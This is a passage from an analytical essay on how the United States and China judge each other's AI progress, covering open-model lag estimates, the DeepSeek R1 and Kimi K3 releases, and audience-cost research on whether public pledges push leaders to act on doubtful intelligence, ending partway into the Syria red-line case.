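The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also compared open models with closed ones, but only on cyber skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, put the gap at four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 matched American models released four months earlier. In a long simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, from October, put the cyber gap at six to seven months.

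CAISI (2026) tested China's DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering cyber, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. It found that the model performed much like GPT-5, a US model that OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open and closed models, general ability | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
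| UK AISI, July 2026 | Best open and closed models, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Best open and closed models, cyber only | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Best released Chinese and American models, five fields | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own scores for V4 Pro, April 2026 | V4 Pro and American models, on benchmarks DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |

Even for a single model, the measured lag depends heavily on the test. V4 Pro was two months behind on DeepSeek's figures, five on UK AISI's short cyber tasks and eight on CAISI's suite. In UK AISI's simulated attack, it did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been among the best at cyber.

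Much of the spread seems to come from the use of public test questions. In CAISI's evaluation, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91 per cent. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and Opus 60. Developers can tune a model to public questions or accidentally include the answers in its training data. CAISI is part of a government that has promised to lead in AI, so its choice of tests deserves some suspicion, but it committed to the list before it had the results.

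The known errors run in both directions. Epoch thinks it may understate the gap, partly because closed laboratories don't always release their best models. UK AISI thinks it slightly underrated the open models because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

The trends differ too. Epoch's general lag averaged three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and was four months in early 2026. UK AISI's cyber lag was six to ten months through most of 2025, then shrank to four to seven months. Epoch's change is small and may mean little. Still, officials can cite the British figures to support a belief that China is catching up, or Epoch's to support a belief that the lead is safe.

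### DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's second inauguration. R1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. It arrived four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, and was the first really capable open reasoning model. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day.

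Much of the shock came from the training cost of about $5.6 million that DeepSeek gave in its technical report on V3, the model from which it built R1. DeepSeek calculated this by multiplying 2.79 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The company stated that the figure excluded earlier research and trial runs. The figure also left out salaries and the later training that turned V3 into R1. It is therefore not comparable with an American laboratory's annual budget, because it covers one training run and the budget covers a whole research programme.

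DeepSeek had published that report in late December, about a month before the market fell, but officials still seem to have missed the importance of the figure and its exclusions. In a passage Arnold quotes, The Cipher Brief said senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise, as did many leading American developers. It inferred that the intelligence agencies had not gone beyond initial research to give a warning. The inference is reasonable but not certain, since officials caught off guard have a motive to say nobody told them.

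Arnold treats R1 as his main example of weak proxies, because DeepSeek needed much less computing infrastructure than its American competitors. It is a good example, but it also shows that better access would not have been enough, because DeepSeek had described its methods publicly and somebody in government still had to read the paper and see what it implied.

People explained R1 in three main ways. DeepSeek's developers credited better algorithms, and many observers accepted that the company had made a breakthrough in efficiency. Others suspected it had obtained chips that American export controls were supposed to deny it. OpenAI and its defenders said DeepSeek had distilled American models. All three explanations could be partly true.

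The Trump administration did not settle on one explanation of DeepSeek's R1, which suggests that its promise to lead in AI did not determine how officials read the evidence. On 23 January Trump signed an order making it American policy to "sustain and enhance" global AI dominance. Four days later he called R1 a wake-up call for American industry but also welcomed the prospect of cheaper AI. His adviser David Sacks said there was substantial evidence of distillation. Howard Lutnick, at his confirmation hearing to become commerce secretary, accused DeepSeek of getting around the chip controls and stealing American technology.

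The pledge of dominance does not easily explain why Trump welcomed cheaper AI, because an efficiency breakthrough means that America's advantage in chips gives it a smaller lead than people had thought. The suspicion of smuggling suited officials committed to export controls, who could blame enforcement instead of the policy, but opponents could cite the same smuggling as proof that the controls don't work. The allegation of distillation fitted the pledge best, since it implies that Chinese success depends on American success, but OpenAI had a commercial reason to make it whatever the government had promised. Existing commitments therefore help explain which reading an official would find convenient, but they would not have helped much in predicting which one he chose.

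The suspicions about how DeepSeek built R1 may be correct, even if they are also convenient. A senior State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to obtain restricted chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek of a campaign to extract capabilities from Claude, and OpenAI told lawmakers that its models were also a target. These claims make the suspicions more plausible, but they do not show how much either practice contributed to R1.

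Washington responded mostly with tools it already had. It had restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that it now needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with earlier rules, and in July it said Washington had promised to grant the licences. An interagency committee also approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, a trade blacklist that cuts a company off from American goods and software unless the supplier gets a licence. By June 2026 the Commerce Department still had not listed it. In *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek*, Reuters attributed the delay to the administration's wish to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, and counted more than 100 other companies that had been approved for the list but not added.

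The delay, like Trump's approval of chip sales to China, suggests that a government that has promised dominance can still put trade first, even after DeepSeek had frightened stock market investors and a committee had approved the listing. The promise may have helped put DeepSeek on the committee's agenda, but the government evidently lost little by going no further.

The newest part of the response was a testing programme, which Trump's AI Action Plan had ordered. In September 2025 CAISI compared R1 and two later DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20 per cent more of the software engineering and cyber tasks. Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates". That is a fair description of the models on sale in September, but all four American models were months newer than R1,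 so the results don't show how far behind DeepSeek was in January.

CAISI also found that one American model cost 35 per cent less to use, on average, than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. This finding is about the price of using a finished model, so it does not test the claim about training costs.

Other evidence suggests that R1 was a real advance by a company that was still some months behind. R1 did not fully catch up with closed models on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) went further in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, writing that nobody had used R1 for economically valuable work, which must be an exaggeration. An official who took R1 as proof that China had caught up would have raised a false alarm, while one who dismissed it as a copy would have been poorly prepared for the Chinese models that followed.

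### Moonshot's Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The company said that K3 trailed the strongest American models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but consistently beat the other models it had tested. American technology shares fell, and Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* compared the drop to the DeepSeek shock. In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, Chow (2026) wrote that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks for the first time, after new models from Moonshot and Alibaba. The article discloses that Alibaba owns his newspaper, the South China Morning Post. Chow also quoted Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, who said, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

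Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the scores of Moonshot's K3 model exceptionally strong. But he wrote in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that some brittleness in the model made him suspect Moonshot had tuned it to the benchmarks. Clark has a stake in how K3 is judged, since it competes with his company's products.

Government testers had firmer evidence a week after the release. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, against 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 tasks that involved turning a software flaw into a working attack, K3 never reached the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The best American models reached it in 20 tasks on average. The testers used only a few benchmarks and called their findings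 preliminary. K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, so a model well behind the leaders can still be dangerous.

The White House had published its own explanation the day before. Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3 (Washington Examiner, *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*). He also claimed that Moonshot had servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and access to more computing power in Thailand (Singh, *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs*). Moonshot credited original changes to the model's architecture. Nvidia's chief executive, who wants to sell more chips to China, also disagreed with the White House (Stan, 2026, *White House*).

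Kratsios had offered this explanation before K3 was public. In April he accused China of distilling American models on an industrial scale. A memo from his office argued that distilled models could cheaply imitate selected benchmark results but could not match the originals, as Fox Business' *White House accuses China of 'industrial-scale' AI technology theft* reported. K3's strong public scores and weak cyber results fit that theory, and The Decoder took them as some support for the accusation.

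The same pattern would appear if Moonshot had tuned K3 to public tests or put little effort into cyber skills. Those explanations fit the pattern about as well as distillation does, so it should barely change anyone's estimate of whether Moonshot used distillation. Kratsios's undisclosed information could be much stronger evidence. His April memo would have been a better guide to how he would read K3 than the promise of dominance, which doesn't address how Chinese companies make their models.

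Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction companies that illegally copied American AI and to place them on the Entity List. The Commerce Department began investigating whether Chinese companies had obtained restricted chips. A Commerce rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' access to large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres by requiring licences. The Business Times reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

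Washington had applied the same approach to chip exports since 2022, and the rule extends it to rented computing. The gap it closes would have mattered even without K3, and it is unclear how far K3 prompted the rule. Private companies may have done as much to slow their rivals. A person familiar with Z.AI's plans blamed the delay of its next flagship model partly on better American safeguards against distillation.

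Washington responded to R1 and K3 with tests, investigations, licences and threats of sanctions. These measures are modest enough to choose on weak evidence, so they reveal little about how officials would treat a doubtful report if they were considering sabotage or a military strike. The same administration, with the same promise to lead, faced both releases, so we cannot observe what it would have done without the promise. The chip controls it tightened were also older than the promise.

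### How Beijing reads American progress

China may find it easier to observe American AI than the reverse. Arnold describes security at American laboratories as shockingly lax and thinks Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate. But the strongest American models are closed, so Chinese testers can query them but can't examine their internals.

Chinese officials have given different public accounts of the gap. In April 2025, three months after R1, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China had to face up to its shortcomings in AI and become self-reliant in chips and basic software. In the summer of 2026, the Commerce Ministry sounded far more confident. According to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the ministry rejected the distillation charge by pointing to the "extremely short interval" between American and Chinese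 releases, and said some Chinese models already had world-leading capabilities.

Chinese models did improve between the two statements, but the speakers also had different aims. Xi was urging officials to work harder, and the ministry was defending Chinese companies against sanctions. Both statements are signals in Jervis's sense, easy to send whether or not they are true, and neither includes an estimate of what American laboratories have built but not released.

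The ministry was more explicit about American intentions. It called the accusations "hegemonic behavior" and treated the threatened sanctions as an attempt to suppress Chinese companies. It also promised to take "all measures necessary" against any action that substantially harmed China's interests. This pledge is conditional but very loose, because the ministry did not define substantial harm or say how China would respond. Its trigger is American sanctions, so China could face pressure to retaliate for a measure that Washington regards as a mild reply to uncertain evidence.

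## Does a public pledge force a government to act on doubtful evidence?

A pledge seems to put pressure on a leader to act, but usually not enough to force a military response that he would otherwise reject. The mild American responses to R1 and K3 don't settle the question. Political scientists' research on threats of military force, which draws on opinion surveys and past crises, offers better evidence. Citizens disapprove of a president who threatens force and then does nothing. They are more forgiving if he was vague about what he would do, or if he says that new information changed his mind. But in the surveys described below, the rival has plainly done what the president warned against, so we can only infer how the public would judge a leader who waited because he was unsure.

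### Tying hands

In 1954 the United States announced a policy of massive retaliation, under which it would answer even minor aggression against an ally with nuclear war. The threat was hard to believe because carrying it out would have invited a Soviet nuclear attack on America. Schelling proposed that governments tie their own hands by making it impossible or very damaging to go back on a threat. In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, the introduction to his book *Untied Hands*, Reiter (2025) traces the idea to a 1956 essay in which Schelling advised governments that wanted maximum credibility to "leave as little room as possible for judgment or discretion".

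The advice to make a binding commitment is dangerous when the evidence is doubtful, because a government must be able to use its judgement to tell a false alarm from a real threat. If it had bound itself to attack any suspicious computing site a rival built, it would have to attack the next one regardless of what its analysts thought was inside.

In 1994, the political scientist James Fearon explained how democratic politics could constrain a leader in a crisis. Voters punish a leader who threatens force and then backs down, and this penalty, called an audience cost, comes on top of whatever the country loses in the dispute. Because a leader risks this penalty by bluffing, the rival has reason to take the threat seriously. But after making the threat, a leader who at first thought the issue wasn't worth a war may come to prefer war to the penalty for retreating. If leaders on both sides commit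 themselves before either learns how determined the other is, they can end up fighting over something that neither considered worth a war.

In 1997 Fearon compared tying hands with sinking costs, which means paying for something, such as extra troops, before any challenge comes. Money spent in advance is gone whether the government acts or waits, so it creates no pressure to act. In the earlier example, a penalty of 20 for waiting lowered the action threshold from 0.30 to 0.10. Spending 20 in advance leaves it at 0.30, unless the money also makes an attack cheaper or more likely to work. Fearon thought leaders should generally prefer tying hands, even though it makes backing down harder and raises the risk of war. One attraction is that a leader who ties his hands faces no penalty if the rival gives way.

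### Sagan's commitment trap

Leaders may also commit themselves to act without meaning to. Sagan (2000), in *The Commitment Trap*, examined the American policy of "calculated ambiguity", under which officials hinted at nuclear retaliation for a chemical or biological attack without promising it. He asked why a rival would believe the hint. Before a crisis, a rival can estimate how much America cares about the issue, how much retaliation would harm it, how tough its president is and whether the world would accept a nuclear response. The rival also knows that the president has a motive to misrepresent all of these, so a new threat shouldn't change its estimates. But the threat does change how much the president's reputation will suffer, at home and abroad, if he fails to carry it out.

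This creates the commitment trap. The rival believes the threat because it expects the president to feel bound by it, but feeling bound may also lead him to use nuclear weapons when he otherwise would not. On Sagan's argument, vagueness doesn't remove the danger, because a rival that sees no commitment has little extra reason to be afraid.

His best example is the Cuban missile crisis. In September 1962 President Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if there were offensive missiles in Cuba, and said the United States would act if Cuba became able to attack it. Neither statement committed him to a particular response. After American aircraft photographed Soviet missiles in October, Kennedy told his advisers that he should have said a month earlier that America didn't care. Since he had said he would not allow them, he thought doing nothing would increase the risks.

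The recordings of those meetings are good evidence that Kennedy felt bound by his pledge. They are weaker evidence of how a pledge affects a leader's response to ambiguous signals, because the photographs left him in little doubt that the missiles were there. The pledge's vague wording left him a choice of responses. His staff drafted a speech announcing an attack on the missile sites, but he ordered a naval quarantine.

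Kennedy's pledge of 22 October is closer to the problem of doubtful evidence. He said America would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack requiring full retaliation. Sagan points out that this increased the pressure on Kennedy to start a nuclear war after an accidental launch, or even after a false warning of a launch. Officials would have had minutes to check such a warning, whereas a government that suspects a secret AI project would normally have much longer to investigate.

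An official's remark can also commit a president to a firmer pledge than he intended. In 1996 American intelligence suspected that Libya was building an underground chemical weapons plant near Tarhunah. A Pentagon official, apparently on his own authority, said he would choose a new nuclear bomb to destroy it. Sagan argues that such slips can trap a president, because journalists report them as policy and senior officials then believe that the country's reputation depends on them. In this case the Pentagon avoided the trap by announcing that it was not considering a nuclear attack on the plant.

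The 1991 Gulf War also fits the theory badly. President George H. W. Bush warned Saddam Hussein that Iraq would "pay a terrible price" for using chemical or biological weapons, for terrorism against the coalition or for destroying Kuwait's oil installations. Hussein ordered terrorist attacks anyway, and Iraqi forces set fire to the oil fields. Bush had privately ruled out nuclear retaliation, and nothing in Sagan's account suggests that the warning made him reconsider. Sagan worries mainly that later presidents may make more explicit threats, because the memoirs of Bush and his colleagues revealed that this one was a bluff.

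Michael Krepon applied the idea to conventional strikes in *The Commitment Trap* (Arms Control Wonk, 2013). He worried that the Obama administration would feel obliged to back its red lines on Syria and Iran with force. His version is closer to the AI case, where sabotage is a more likely threat than nuclear war.

### Do voters punish a broken threat?

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) provided the first direct evidence that leaders lose public approval when they make a threat and don't carry it out. In survey experiments, respondents read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. Some read that the president had said America would stay out, and others that he had threatened to push the invaders out and then did nothing. America stays out in both stories, so any difference in approval comes from the threat. Approval was lower after the empty threat across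 a wide range of conditions, and the penalty was larger when the president had escalated further.

In *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015), 72 per cent of respondents said they disapproved because the president had said one thing and done another, which fits Fearon's theory. Excluding respondents who thought him incompetent for misreading the situation lowers the figure to 61 per cent.

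However, Tomz's comparison doesn't separate two reasons voters might disapprove of a president who bluffs. He has broken his word, but he has also threatened a war, which some voters would dislike even if he meant it. Kertzer and Brutger designed a 2016 experiment to separate these reasons. According to a summary on the research site PoliSciData, they found that audiences punish leaders for both, and that the result depends heavily on who the leader's supporters are. Earlier experiments may therefore have exaggerated how much people care whether leaders keep their word.

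Only the penalty for inconsistency pushes a leader to act. By the time a doubtful report arrives, he has already lost support for making the threat, and attacking won't win it back. If 5 of the 20 units in the earlier example are a penalty for having made the threat, only the other 15 affect his decision, and the action threshold falls to 0.15 instead of 0.10.

### Is doubt an acceptable excuse?

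Levendusky and Horowitz came closest to testing this in a survey experiment published in 2012, in which the president explained that new information had led him to back down. Snyder and Borghard's *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) quotes an early draft of that study as finding that audience costs "shrink dramatically" when the president can shape how the public sees the crisis.

Levy and colleagues repeated the test with 2,226 respondents, in six groups of roughly 370. They also examined the opposite inconsistency, in which a president promises to stay out of a conflict and then sends in troops. Respondents punished both presidents, but they punished the one who dropped a threat more. New information reduced both penalties, but it helped the president who dropped a threat more, and respondents even rewarded him for changing course.

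The excuse doesn't seem to depend on the kind of president who makes it. *Is There a Trump Effect?* (Evers, Fisher and Schaaf, 2019) found that both Trump and Obama could reduce the penalty for backing down by saying that doing so served America's interest.

When the evidence is ambiguous, a leader who has promised to stop a rival's AI breakthrough could similarly argue that the intelligence is too weak to justify an attack. Voters who accept this would penalize him only if he waits and the threat turns out to be real. In the example, this penalty lowered the threshold only from 0.30 to 0.25.

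Doubt is probably a weaker excuse than new information, though. The presidents in these experiments could claim to have learned something since making their threats. Evidence about a rival's AI is unclear from the start, so the opposition could ask why the president promised to act on something he couldn't reliably detect. The excuse would be more convincing if the pledge had said how sure he needed to be before acting.

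Voters would also struggle to check the evidence. Slantchev (2006), in *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*, links audience costs to citizens' ability to punish policies they would reject if they knew their quality. Potter and Baum (2010) argue in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication* that audience cost theory depends on a free press, because the public has no other reliable way to learn whether a foreign policy has succeeded. Journalists can report from a war zone, but they can rarely inspect a secret laboratory or read the classified report about it. A president might therefore find it easier to wait, since nobody could prove him wrong. But he could lose control of the story if an official leaked the report's most alarming page.

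An American case shows that a leader can back down from a threat more easily once the facts are known. The Reagan administration threatened Nicaragua over a suspected delivery of Soviet MiG fighters, and dropped the threat when it realised that the Soviet Union wasn't sending any. Snyder and Borghard use the episode to show how a leader can back out of a threat by saying that circumstances have changed. An administration can find out whether a ship carries fighter aircraft, but it may never learn what a rival's unreleased model could do, so a president who chose to wait might have to defend that choice for years.

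### Vague threats

The most direct test of Sagan's trap was an online survey of 1,001 American adults. Respondents read social media posts by a fictional President Smith, who had intelligence that North Korea was about to launch a chemical attack. In one version, he only announced the intelligence. In another, he added that the response would be "absolutely overwhelming and devastating" and that all military options were on the table. In a third, he threatened to use nuclear weapons. In the scenario, North Korea then attacked Okinawa, killing 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American troops, and Smith ordered either a nuclear or a non-nuclear military response.

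When Smith chose the non-nuclear response, his approval was about the same whether he had made the vague threat or no threat. The small difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.627). His approval was clearly lower if he had explicitly threatened to use nuclear weapons (p < 0.001).

In a follow-up, respondents thought nuclear use was almost as likely after the vague threat as after the explicit one. They apparently understood that Smith might use nuclear weapons, but did not think he had promised to.

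The researchers also asked whether Smith would have done better to carry out the threat. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, had criticised Tomz for measuring the penalty for backing down without comparing it with the political damage from going to war. A president who breaks his word can lose support and still be better off than if he had kept it. After the vague threat, respondents approved of Smith much less when he used nuclear weapons than when he didn't. Neither kind of threat made them more likely to want nuclear weapons used.

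These results are strong evidence against a trap created by vague nuclear threats, at least among American voters. They don't apply directly to AI, because nuclear weapons horrify many people, whereas voters might well prefer sabotaging a computing site to backing down. Smith also "backed down" by ordering a conventional military response, so the experiment didn't test doing nothing. Each of the six versions of the story had only about 167 readers, which is too few to rule out a small penalty.

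Chinese citizens also seem to treat vague and explicit threats differently. Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe (2019) ran two survey experiments on China's territorial and maritime disputes. Respondents disapproved more of inaction after an explicit threat of force, which suggests that leaders who aren't chosen in competitive elections can face something like an audience cost. But vague threats that weren't carried out could increase approval. On this evidence, the Commerce Ministry's promise to take "all measures necessary" against American sanctions could win support at home without putting much pressure on Beijing to act drastically.

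In another survey experiment, Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston found that the Chinese government could also make backing down in a territorial crisis more acceptable by giving reasons, such as the harm a conflict would do to China's economic development. Respondents in an authoritarian country may hide their real opinions, so the exact levels of approval are less reliable than the differences between groups who read different statements.

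### The sceptics

In an article subtitled *A Penny, Not a Pound*, Snyder and Borghard doubt that audience costs matter much outside surveys. They searched crises since 1945 for democratic leaders whom the public had punished for an empty threat and found hardly any.

Their clearest case is the Suez crisis of 1956. Britain and France gave President Nasser of Egypt a public ultimatum, attacked when he defied it, and withdrew within days under American financial pressure. British voters do not seem to have punished the prime minister, Anthony Eden, severely for failing to follow through on his threat. A few days after the ceasefire, 53 per cent of the British public agreed with how he had handled the situation. He resigned in January 1957 because of his health, and his party increased its majority at the next election. Earlier in the crisis, 49 per cent had opposed an ultimatum backed by troops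 and 34 per cent had supported one, so many voters were probably relieved that he had stopped.

President Carter lost support over the American hostages in Iran, but Snyder and Borghard don't attribute this to a broken threat. By January 1980, 58 per cent of Americans already thought he should have taken stronger action, and he didn't threaten military action to free the hostages until April. Similarly, if American voters already fear China's progress in AI, they may punish a president for looking weak whether or not he has pledged to stay ahead. The pledge would then add little pressure to act.

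Snyder and Borghard also argue that leaders rarely make threats that would bind them. They cite an earlier study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found no threat that created a new commitment. Leaders usually left open when, where or how they would respond. Those who issued a clear ultimatum had almost always already decided to fight. When leaders wanted to retreat, they could say that the rival's act wasn't the kind they had meant or that they would respond later by other means. Ambiguous evidence about a rival's AI would make the first excuse especially easy.

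The targets of threats may not notice audience costs either. Snyder and Borghard found no sign that Nasser thought about what British voters would do to Eden if he backed down. Film of an antiwar rally in Trafalgar Square encouraged Nasser by suggesting that democratic politics had made Eden's threat less credible.

Reiter extends the argument to alliances and other commitments to go to war. He thinks governments fear the "wrong war", one that a commitment drags them into against their interests. They therefore prefer to sink costs, which makes a commitment more believable without removing the option of staying out. In his account, every alliance treaty since 1945 is worded flexibly enough that a member could stay out of a war without violating the treaty. He accepts that leaders sometimes tie their hands, but thinks they do so rarely and as little as possible.

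Defenders of audience costs reply that the largest penalties are hard to see in the historical record. Suppose the penalty for breaking a threat would be 5 units for some leaders and 40 for others. The leaders facing 40 will avoid making threats, or will carry them out. If their rivals know this and give way, nobody will see the penalty. A historian who looks only at broken threats will find mostly leaders who faced a penalty of 5, and may conclude that audience costs are small.

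Snyder and Borghard accept part of this, but they answer that the theory requires leaders to take some risk of punishment, and that leaders do sometimes publicly back down from threats, as Eden did over Suez. Suez is only one case, though, and the ultimatum was unpopular from the start, so it doesn't show what happens when a leader drops a threat that voters support.

Missing cases are a particular problem when the evidence is doubtful. A leader whose pledge pushed him into attacking on weak intelligence would appear in the record as someone who kept his word. Historians would need private records like Kennedy's to learn that the leader had wanted to wait. Still, if leaders expect heavy penalties for breaking a pledge, they have a strong reason to keep their pledges vague. The defence of audience costs therefore supports Reiter's description of how leaders behave, even if he underestimates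 the penalty for breaking a clear pledge.

### What surveys can say about leaders

In an opinion survey, citizens read about a leader and then say whether they approve. Because researchers decide at random who reads which version, the survey can show that a threat changed approval, but not that a president would notice the change or care about it more than about starting a war. Snyder and Borghard also think surveys make the broken promise unusually prominent, since respondents read the threat and the retreat within minutes of each other. In a real crisis, news coverage of other events would make both less noticeable.

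A pledge can also trap a president who wrongly believes that voters will punish him for waiting. The researchers who tested Sagan's argument acknowledged this and called for similar experiments on political elites. Reiter himself cites President Johnson as an exception, because Johnson believed in 1964 that an alliance obliged America to defend South Vietnam. But Reiter also thinks Johnson understood that the treaty gave him plenty of room to stay out, so it is hard to say how much the commitment influenced him.

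The reactions of allies and rivals also matter, and surveys of American voters don't measure them. A president might attack on doubtful evidence to convince other countries that America keeps its word, but this could backfire. According to the political scientist Schwartz, whose research appears in the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *In Practice*, a country that fights to protect its reputation for resolve can look less resolved if its direct security interests are small or the war is costly, because adversaries see signs of war weariness. An attack on a harmless laboratory could have this effect if it started a war, though a single act of sabotage might not.

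### Which AI pledges the results cover

The experiments apply most directly to explicit threats to use force if a rival takes a stated action. A public promise to destroy a rival's computing site if it grew past a certain size would be close to such a threat. If the site passed that size, a president who did nothing would probably lose some support, though he could recover much of it by explaining what he had since learned about the site.

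Sabotage differs from an invasion because a government can do it secretly. A president could let voters believe he had sabotaged a site when he hadn't, or sabotage it and take the blame for seeming to do nothing. Audience costs depend on the public comparing a leader's words with his actions, and with sabotage the public might never know what he did.

A promise not to attack a rival's AI projects resembles the promise to stay out of a war in Levy and colleagues' experiment. A president who broke it would lose public approval, and new intelligence would help him less than it helps a president who abandons a threat. A restraint pledge might therefore influence a government with doubtful evidence more than a threat does, even though respondents disapproved more of the broken threat when the president gave no excuse. But the promise in the experiment concerned somebody else's war, and respondents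 might be quicker to forgive a president who broke his word to stop a danger to the United States.

Trade measures may work differently. In *Trade Rage*, Clark found that Americans punish a president for threatening to raise tariffs but generally support him when he backs down, apparently because they don't want to pay higher prices. A president who threatened tariffs over a rival's AI could probably drop the threat without losing public support. Because controls on chip exports cost Nvidia far more than they cost shoppers, voters would have less reason to welcome a president backing down on them, but Nvidia would have a strong reason to lobby for it.

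None of the experiments covers a pledge to hold a position, like the American promise to lead the world in AI, which a president doesn't break by waiting. Snyder and Borghard also limit their conclusions to threats made during a crisis, which excludes commitments made long before one. If a Chinese model overtook the best American ones, voters might punish the president for falling behind, but he could try to satisfy them by giving American laboratories more money instead of attacking Chinese ones.

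## What did leaders do when a red line met uncertain intelligence?

Leaders who had made public pledges have sometimes treated doubtful intelligence as a reason to wait, and have sometimes used force despite it. Three well-documented cases concern chemical weapons in Syria in 2012 and 2013, a secret Syrian reactor in 2007, and Iran's nuclear programme from 2025. Analysts' stated confidence is a poor guide to what leaders did in these cases. The likely consequences of using force and each leader's fear of waiting seem to explain more.

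### Obama's red line in Syria

On 20 August 2012 a reporter asked President Obama whether he might use the American military to secure Syria's chemical weapons. The White House's *Remarks and an Exchange With Reporters Following a Press Briefing* (2012) records his answer. He said his red line was seeing "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons moved or used. That would "change my calculus", he said, and there would be "enormous consequences". He didn't specify how many weapons he meant or what the consequences would be.

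By the next spring, several small attacks had been reported. On 25 April 2013 the White House told a group of senators that American intelligence agencies believed, "with varying degrees of confidence", that Bashar al-Assad's government had used the nerve agent sarin on a small scale. The evidence included samples from people's bodies, but officials could not trace who had handled the samples on the way to the laboratory (the "chain of custody"), so they could not confirm how the exposure had happened.

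A small attack was arguably not "a whole bunch", so Obama's wording gave his officials an easy reason not to act, but they didn't use it. One of them told reporters in a White House briefing that day that the red line was the use of chemical weapons or their transfer to terrorists. He questioned the evidence instead, saying that because the administration took the line so seriously, it had to investigate fully and find "airtight" information. One reason he gave was America's past intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, which reporters would have understood as a reference to Iraq.

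Five days later Obama described the evidence as weaker than his own official had. The official had said that any use of chemical weapons would very likely have originated with Assad's government. Obama said that "we don't know how they were used, when they were used, who used them" (American Presidency Project, *The President's News Conference*, 2013). He may have discounted his agencies' judgement, or he may have meant that he could not yet prove it to anybody else. He did say that acting without hard evidence could leave America unable to win international support.

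America's allies had publicly drawn firmer conclusions. The British Foreign Office called its information "limited but persuasive", according to the public radio station WRVO (2013). A senior Israeli military intelligence officer said that week that Assad's forces had used chemical weapons several times. Senator John McCain, who wanted Obama to intervene, thought the White House had worded its letter to give the president "an out" (Christian Science Monitor's *White House all but sure Syria used chemical weapons*).

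### Did the pledge raise the standard of proof?

The official argued that a serious pledge requires better evidence. This does not contradict the binding effect described earlier, in which a penalty for waiting makes a government act at a lower probability, because a government can demand strong proof even when its pledge has made it more willing to act.

Suppose, as before, that a real threat does 70 units of harm. Military action does 30 units of harm whether or not the threat is real, and prevents only 20 of the 70. Without a pledge, the government should never act, even if it is certain, because it would do 30 units of harm to prevent 20. Now suppose a pledge adds a penalty of 20 for failing to act against a real threat. Acting then avoids 40 units if the threat is real, so it is worthwhile once the probability of a real threat exceeds 30/40, or 0.75. The pledge has made the government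 more willing to act, though an outsider who saw it insist on strong evidence might conclude that the pledge had made it cautious.

The administration's response to better evidence is therefore more informative than what officials said in April. On 13 June it announced that the agencies now had high confidence. Rhodes (2013), in *Statement by Deputy National Security Advisor for Strategic Communications Ben Rhodes*, put the known deaths from chemical attacks at 100 to 150. The samples still didn't show where people had been exposed to the sarin or who had released it. The agencies drew their confidence from other reporting, including information about Syrian officials planning the attacks. The administration had evidently stopped treating this gap, which it had stressed in April, as decisive.

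Rhodes said the use of chemical weapons had changed the president's calculus. Obama responded by increasing aid to the Syrian opposition, including military support for the rebels' Supreme Military Council. He had not decided on a no-fly zone, which Rhodes said would carry "great and open-ended costs" and might not help much (White House's *On-the-Record Conference Call by Deputy National Security Advisor for Strategic Communications*). More certainty about the sarin would not have reduced those costs.

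The pledge may have produced some of the extra aid, but Rhodes also cited the growing role of Iran and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah in the war as a reason for urgency. The demand for proof looks mostly like a way for a reluctant president to buy time, though his doubt may still have been sincere. After Iraq, any American president would have been wary of going to war over reports he couldn't confirm, whether or not he had drawn a red line.

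### The attack of August 2013

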